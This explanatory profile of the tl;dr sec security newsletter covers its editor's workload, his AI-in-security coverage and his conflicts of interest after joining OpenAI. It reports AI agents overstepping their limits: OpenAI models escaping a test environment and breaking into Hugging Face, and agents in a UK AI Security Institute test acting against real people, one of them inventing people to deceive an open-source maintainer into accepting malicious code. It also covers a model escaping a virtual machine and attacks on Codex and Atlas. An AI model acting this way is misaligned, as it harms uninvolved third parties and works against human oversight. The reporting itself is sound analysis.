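The newsletter also depends on Gibler having a free evening. When he reached issue 300 in autumn 2025, he estimated in tl;dr sec's *Security Headcount Ratios + Hiring Plan, MCP Security, Compliance* that each issue had taken him 10 to 20 hours, or 3,000 to 6,000 hours in all. He wrote that he could not do his best at either Semgrep or the newsletter while doing both, and that he had never managed to write issues ahead of time. He explained in tl;dr sec's *AWS Pathfinding Labs, Running Codex Safely at OpenAI, Glasswing Updates* that he finished issue 330 using his phone's connection after his home internet went down.

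This sometimes affects the content. In the week of issue 321, attackers compromised Trivy and then LiteLLM, a software package for connecting programs to language models, and used it to steal passwords and keys. For many readers this was among the most urgent news of the week, but the issue has only a few links about the attack and hardly any explanation. Gibler told readers he had been at conferences non-stop and had not had time to understand what happened. In September 2026, he postponed an issue to the following week for the first time in six years, after a week in which OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and he spoke at its event for security executives.

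## How did AI become a recurring subject, and what does he say about it?

AI became a regular part of tl;dr sec over the winter of 2022–23, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Just after Thanksgiving 2022, Gibler's *Application Security Foundations, Machine Learning Uses, Blackbox Regex Fuzzing* collected a range of uses for machine learning. A December issue listed ChatGPT and machine learning as separate topics. By spring, machine learning had "unintentionally become a regular section", he wrote in *The Future of Security Engineering, Awesome Kubernetes Threat Detection, ChatGPT Plugins*, and he hoped readers didn't find it annoying.

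In the same issue he called himself a long-time AI sceptic. He still felt that many vendors greatly exaggerated what AI did for their products, and that at some companies the "AI" was really cheap analysts in another country. But in July 2023 he began tl;dr sec's *AI and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), an overview of how people were using AI in security. His digest of AI conference talks followed on 28 August 2024, according to tl;dr sec's summaries page.

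The headlines, which usually name two or three items from the issue, show how far the subject has spread. The table counts a headline if it mentions AI, machine learning, language models or agents, or names an AI company.

| Issues | Period | Headlines | Headlines naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scattered issues from 27 to 70 | 2020 to early 2021 | 7 | 0 |
| 107–134 and 139–157 | Late 2021 to autumn 2022 | 47 | 2 |
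| 193–202 | 2023 | 10 | 6 |
| 341–354, except 349 and 352 | August to November 2026 | 12 | 11 |

*Detection as Code, Vault Authentication Bugs, Fingerprinting Exploit Developers* (2020) is a typical early tl;dr sec headline, and it doesn't mention AI. In the newsletter's autumn 2026 list, one headline counts as an AI headline only because it names Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A looser rule would add a 2022 headline about generating art from a blog post, but that would hardly change the overall pattern.

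The shift toward AI shows in tl;dr sec's contents as well as its headlines. Headlines alone could exaggerate the shift, since Gibler presumably picks items that will get people to open the email. In issue 340, *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, eight of the 11 main items concern AI. Four of those eight appear outside the AI section, under headings such as cloud security.

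### What decides how well AI finds vulnerabilities

In issue 332 of tl;dr sec, Gibler wrote that AI's success at finding vulnerabilities depends on the model, the scaffolding, the prompt and how much the user is willing to spend. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its task and checks its output. AI companies tend to credit the model when AI finds a vulnerability, while security vendors tend to credit the scaffolding. For Gibler, the practical question is how much risk a buyer removes and at what price.

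Gibler was commenting on an experiment by John McIntosh. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and McIntosh tried to find it again with two small models that anyone can download. They found it, but the scaffolding also let through 30 false positives. When McIntosh kept the same models but added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach and control the code in question, the false positives fell to five and the real flaw stayed on the list. McIntosh knew in advance which flaw he was looking for, so the experiment is better evidence about sorting reports than about discovering flaws.

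In a second experiment, which Gibler covered in issue 344 of tl;dr sec, McIntosh changed the model instead, testing versions whose weights had been edited to stop them refusing requests. The most heavily edited version accepted 96% of candidate flaws as real, compared with 65% for the original. It produced 138 false positives and never found the known flaw.

Scaffolding may matter less as models improve. In July 2026 Gibler wrote in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis* that better models get useful results from simpler prompts, and that security researchers on his team at OpenAI had found the same. But a Semgrep test he covered in issue 335 suggests that scaffolding still helped a lot that summer. The test used F1 scores, which combine the share of reports that are correct with the share of real flaws found. On IDOR flaws, the freely downloadable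 Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 39% with a basic set-up, Claude Code scored 32%, and Semgrep's own product, with its list of endpoints, scored between 53% and 61%. GLM cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found, so a buyer with a small budget might still prefer it.

### Can AI eliminate vulnerability classes?

Gibler had argued for years that secure defaults were a better investment than finding flaws one at a time. In issue 332 of tl;dr sec, he wrote that working at OpenAI made eliminating vulnerability classes feel "tractable in a way it never has before". He thought the security community could meaningfully improve the world's security within a few years.

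He didn't explain how, and left a fuller account for a later post. A secure library protects new code, but someone still has to find and replace the unsafe calls in old code. Few companies have the staff for this tedious work, which AI could presumably do.

Some of the work he has covered fits this reading. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, used AI to scan more than 300 popular packages in a month, according to issue 335 of tl;dr sec. In one case, 200 code repositories received the same fix from a central template. At Figma, agents steer developers towards safe patterns as they write code, and one kind of logging bug fell by about half, according to tl;dr sec. Other work is closer to what he used to argue against. A November issue of tl;dr sec led with an OpenAI system that had found 948 flaws in Linux that each let a user gain privileges they shouldn't have.

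In issue 341 of tl;dr sec, Gibler summarised an essay by the security researcher Shubham Shah. Shah doubts that whole classes of vulnerability will disappear, because the industry has been dealing with the same ones for 20 years. He expects a difficult period in which AI finds flaws faster than before and old software stays vulnerable for years, although software written by AI may end up well secured.

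Twenty years without success is weaker evidence than it sounds, since for nearly all of that time no machine could rewrite code. Shah gets better support from a Datadog test that Gibler covered in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). Datadog had three AI coding tools build a website for sharing private documents, and all six versions had the IDOR flaw, letting any logged-in user open other people's documents. The instructions didn't specify who should have access, and the tools didn't infer it. Secure defaults can't determine that either, so Gibler's optimism is easiest to believe for flaws like SQL injection.

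People may also be too slow to understand flaws as fast as AI finds them. Shah wrote the essay in response to a serious WordPress flaw that the researcher Adam Kues found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for about $25. Commenting on it in tl;dr sec, Gibler wrote that his researchers at OpenAI often need two to five times as long to understand an attack as the model needs to find and build it. If a person has to understand each flaw before it is fixed, the backlog of unfixed flaws will grow.

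Assuming that flaws would keep coming, Gibler advised defenders in September to build on small, hardened components and choose software that gets updates quickly. His advice came after Trail of Bits showed that an OpenAI model could break out of an ordinary virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to contain whatever runs inside it.

He has also written about how AI affects people who find security flaws for a living. In tl;dr sec, he described bug bounties as in a tough spot. The best researchers use AI to earn more than ever, newcomers struggle to break in, and the platforms that run them receive large numbers of plausible but worthless reports. Many researchers were angry that one platform, HackerOne, might train AI on their submissions. Gibler thought it would be illogical for platforms not to build agents that sort reports and eventually do the testing themselves, because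 a competitor would.

### The move to OpenAI

Gibler's move to OpenAI began when one of its recruiters contacted him, according to issue 332 of tl;dr sec. Aiello, his partner in the new job, had been chief technology officer of Secureworks and head of information security at Goldman Sachs, and had led product development for Google Cloud's security business.

Gibler said his future colleagues were a main reason he joined OpenAI. In interviews, several of them told him unprompted that they felt a moral responsibility to help secure the world's software as models improved. After he joined, he decided that they meant it. He wrote that the company had "easily already spent millions" on securing open-source software and critical infrastructure without taking public credit. Readers have only his word for the sum, which he gave soon after starting.

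He also said he hoped to work for the whole security industry while at OpenAI, an idea he took from his friend Rami McCarthy's post about joining another company. He promised to continue the newsletter and keep including good work from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

The job has made his position as a writer more awkward. In August, he told tl;dr sec readers that he was used to speaking for himself and now had to remember that people might mistake his offhand remarks for OpenAI policy, which he said they were not. He was also meeting journalists and working closely with the communications staff.

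In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that freely downloadable models were catching up with closed ones at hacking. Two Chinese models now matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Gibler commented in tl;dr sec's *OpenAI and Hugging Face, Accelerating EDR Evasion, Google's Mantis* that Western governments were right to want safeguards on American models, but that slowing the release of those models helps Chinese ones catch up. He wrote that he had not fully appreciated this before working at an AI company.

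The institute's figures show that the gap is closing but don't establish that slower releases are the cause. Quicker releases would also benefit OpenAI commercially and give everyone, including attackers, new models sooner. The better argument for wide access is that restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in that month, Anthropic's Claude models refused to analyse the logs because of their safety rules. The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, as Gibler reported in tl;dr sec.

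### The Hugging Face break-in

That break-in involved his new employer. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions.

Gibler told tl;dr sec readers that he had seen events unfold from the inside and had contributed to OpenAI's blog post about them. He couldn't say more, except that his colleagues had impressed him. He disclosed his involvement clearly, but it also gave him a reason to stay quiet about a major incident of the kind he usually explains to readers.

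Over the following weeks, he pointed readers to other people's accounts. He summarised the report by Hugging Face, the victim, in tl;dr sec and called it a great read. In August he recommended a talk on the incident by two OpenAI colleagues, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, and praised both men personally. He then recommended OpenAI's full 38-page technical report. None of these issues contains his own assessment of what OpenAI did wrong.

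In the July issue he also linked to an interview with the security executive Alex Stamos and picked out two quotations. In one, Stamos said the break-in could not have been a marketing stunt. In the other, he said everyone he knew at OpenAI hated how Anthropic had marketed Mythos. Gibler added no comment, but both quotations favour his employer.

### An agent that deceived people

Two weeks later Gibler wrote in tl;dr sec about a UK AI Security Institute test in which agents had also gone beyond their instructions. The institute had given them hacking exercises with internet access and with safety filters switched off. According to his summary, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

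Gibler found this more worrying than an agent that is told to find unknown flaws and finds extra ones to complete its task. He hoped that even models skilled at hacking "would not be inclined to bully humans", though he acknowledged that his view might be wrong. There is a good case for his view, because an agent that uses an extra flaw may have misjudged how far its permission went, while one that invents people is working directly against human oversight.

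But the milder half of his comparison closely resembles what OpenAI's models had done, and it leaves out that the models broke into another company, Hugging Face. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer had agreed to take part in the test.

He ended by noting that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and added a wide-eyes emoji. His summary doesn't give the number of runs for each model, out of 122 in total, and the comparison means little without it. If these were the only two models and each had 61 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions about eight times as often. If Mythos 5 had 109 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 13, the rates were about the same. The 19 actions also occurred in only 10 runs, so a few bad runs could account for much of the difference. Anthropic's model may well have behaved worse, but the two totals aren't enough to show by how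 much.

### Covering his employers and their rivals

Gibler has kept his promise to cover Anthropic. The tl;dr sec issue that announced his new job included Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for using Claude in cyberattacks. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out less for technical skill than for scaffolding that let Claude carry out whole attacks by itself. In the newsletter, Gibler called the study "really cool" and mentioned his friends at the company. He also praised Anthropic's work on breaking codes, in which Mythos had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's next threat report was in the headline of a September issue.

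He still reports flaws in OpenAI's products. Recent issues of tl;dr sec covered a way for a malicious project to run code through Codex, an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, and a test in which an email assistant running on Google and OpenAI models sent passwords to a stranger.

The slant shows in his remarks. In eight issues of tl;dr sec from June to September 2026 (332, 335, 338 to 341, 343 and 344), he made several pointed asides about Anthropic and none about OpenAI. Besides the 17 to two comparison, he noted that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July three break-ins by its own models, although the earliest dated from April. He wondered whether anyone would have discovered them if OpenAI had not published first. When Claude refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, he remarked that the report mentioned no refusals by OpenAI models, although it did not mention anyone trying them either. He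 also told readers that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was more than an incremental improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful to hear from someone who has used both, but it is also publicity for his employer.

Each of these remarks is defensible, and he usually softens them. After remarking on Anthropic's delay, for example, he added that it was great to see companies publishing such reports. Taken together, though, the remarks make him a better guide to which research is worth reading than to which of the two companies behaves better.

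The same problem arose earlier with Semgrep. In November 2025 Gibler used tl;dr sec to advertise jobs on the company's research team. Four of those eight issues from 2026 contain an item by Semgrep staff, although he had left the company by then. In issue 332 he praised its engineers for making taint analysis faster, and made clear that he had worked with them.

Issue 335 of tl;dr sec covers benchmarks from Semgrep and its competitor Snyk one after the other, which allows a more direct comparison. In each benchmark, the company's own product came out ahead. Gibler liked Semgrep's and politely asked which programming languages it covered and how many examples it had. He dismissed Snyk's, as described earlier.

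His objection about familiar applications could also apply to Semgrep, which used its own data too. There was still reason to treat the two differently, since Snyk's scanner could hardly lose a test based on its own findings, while Semgrep's product got a far from perfect score on its own test. The item on Semgrep's benchmark doesn't mention that Gibler had led the company's security research until the month before.
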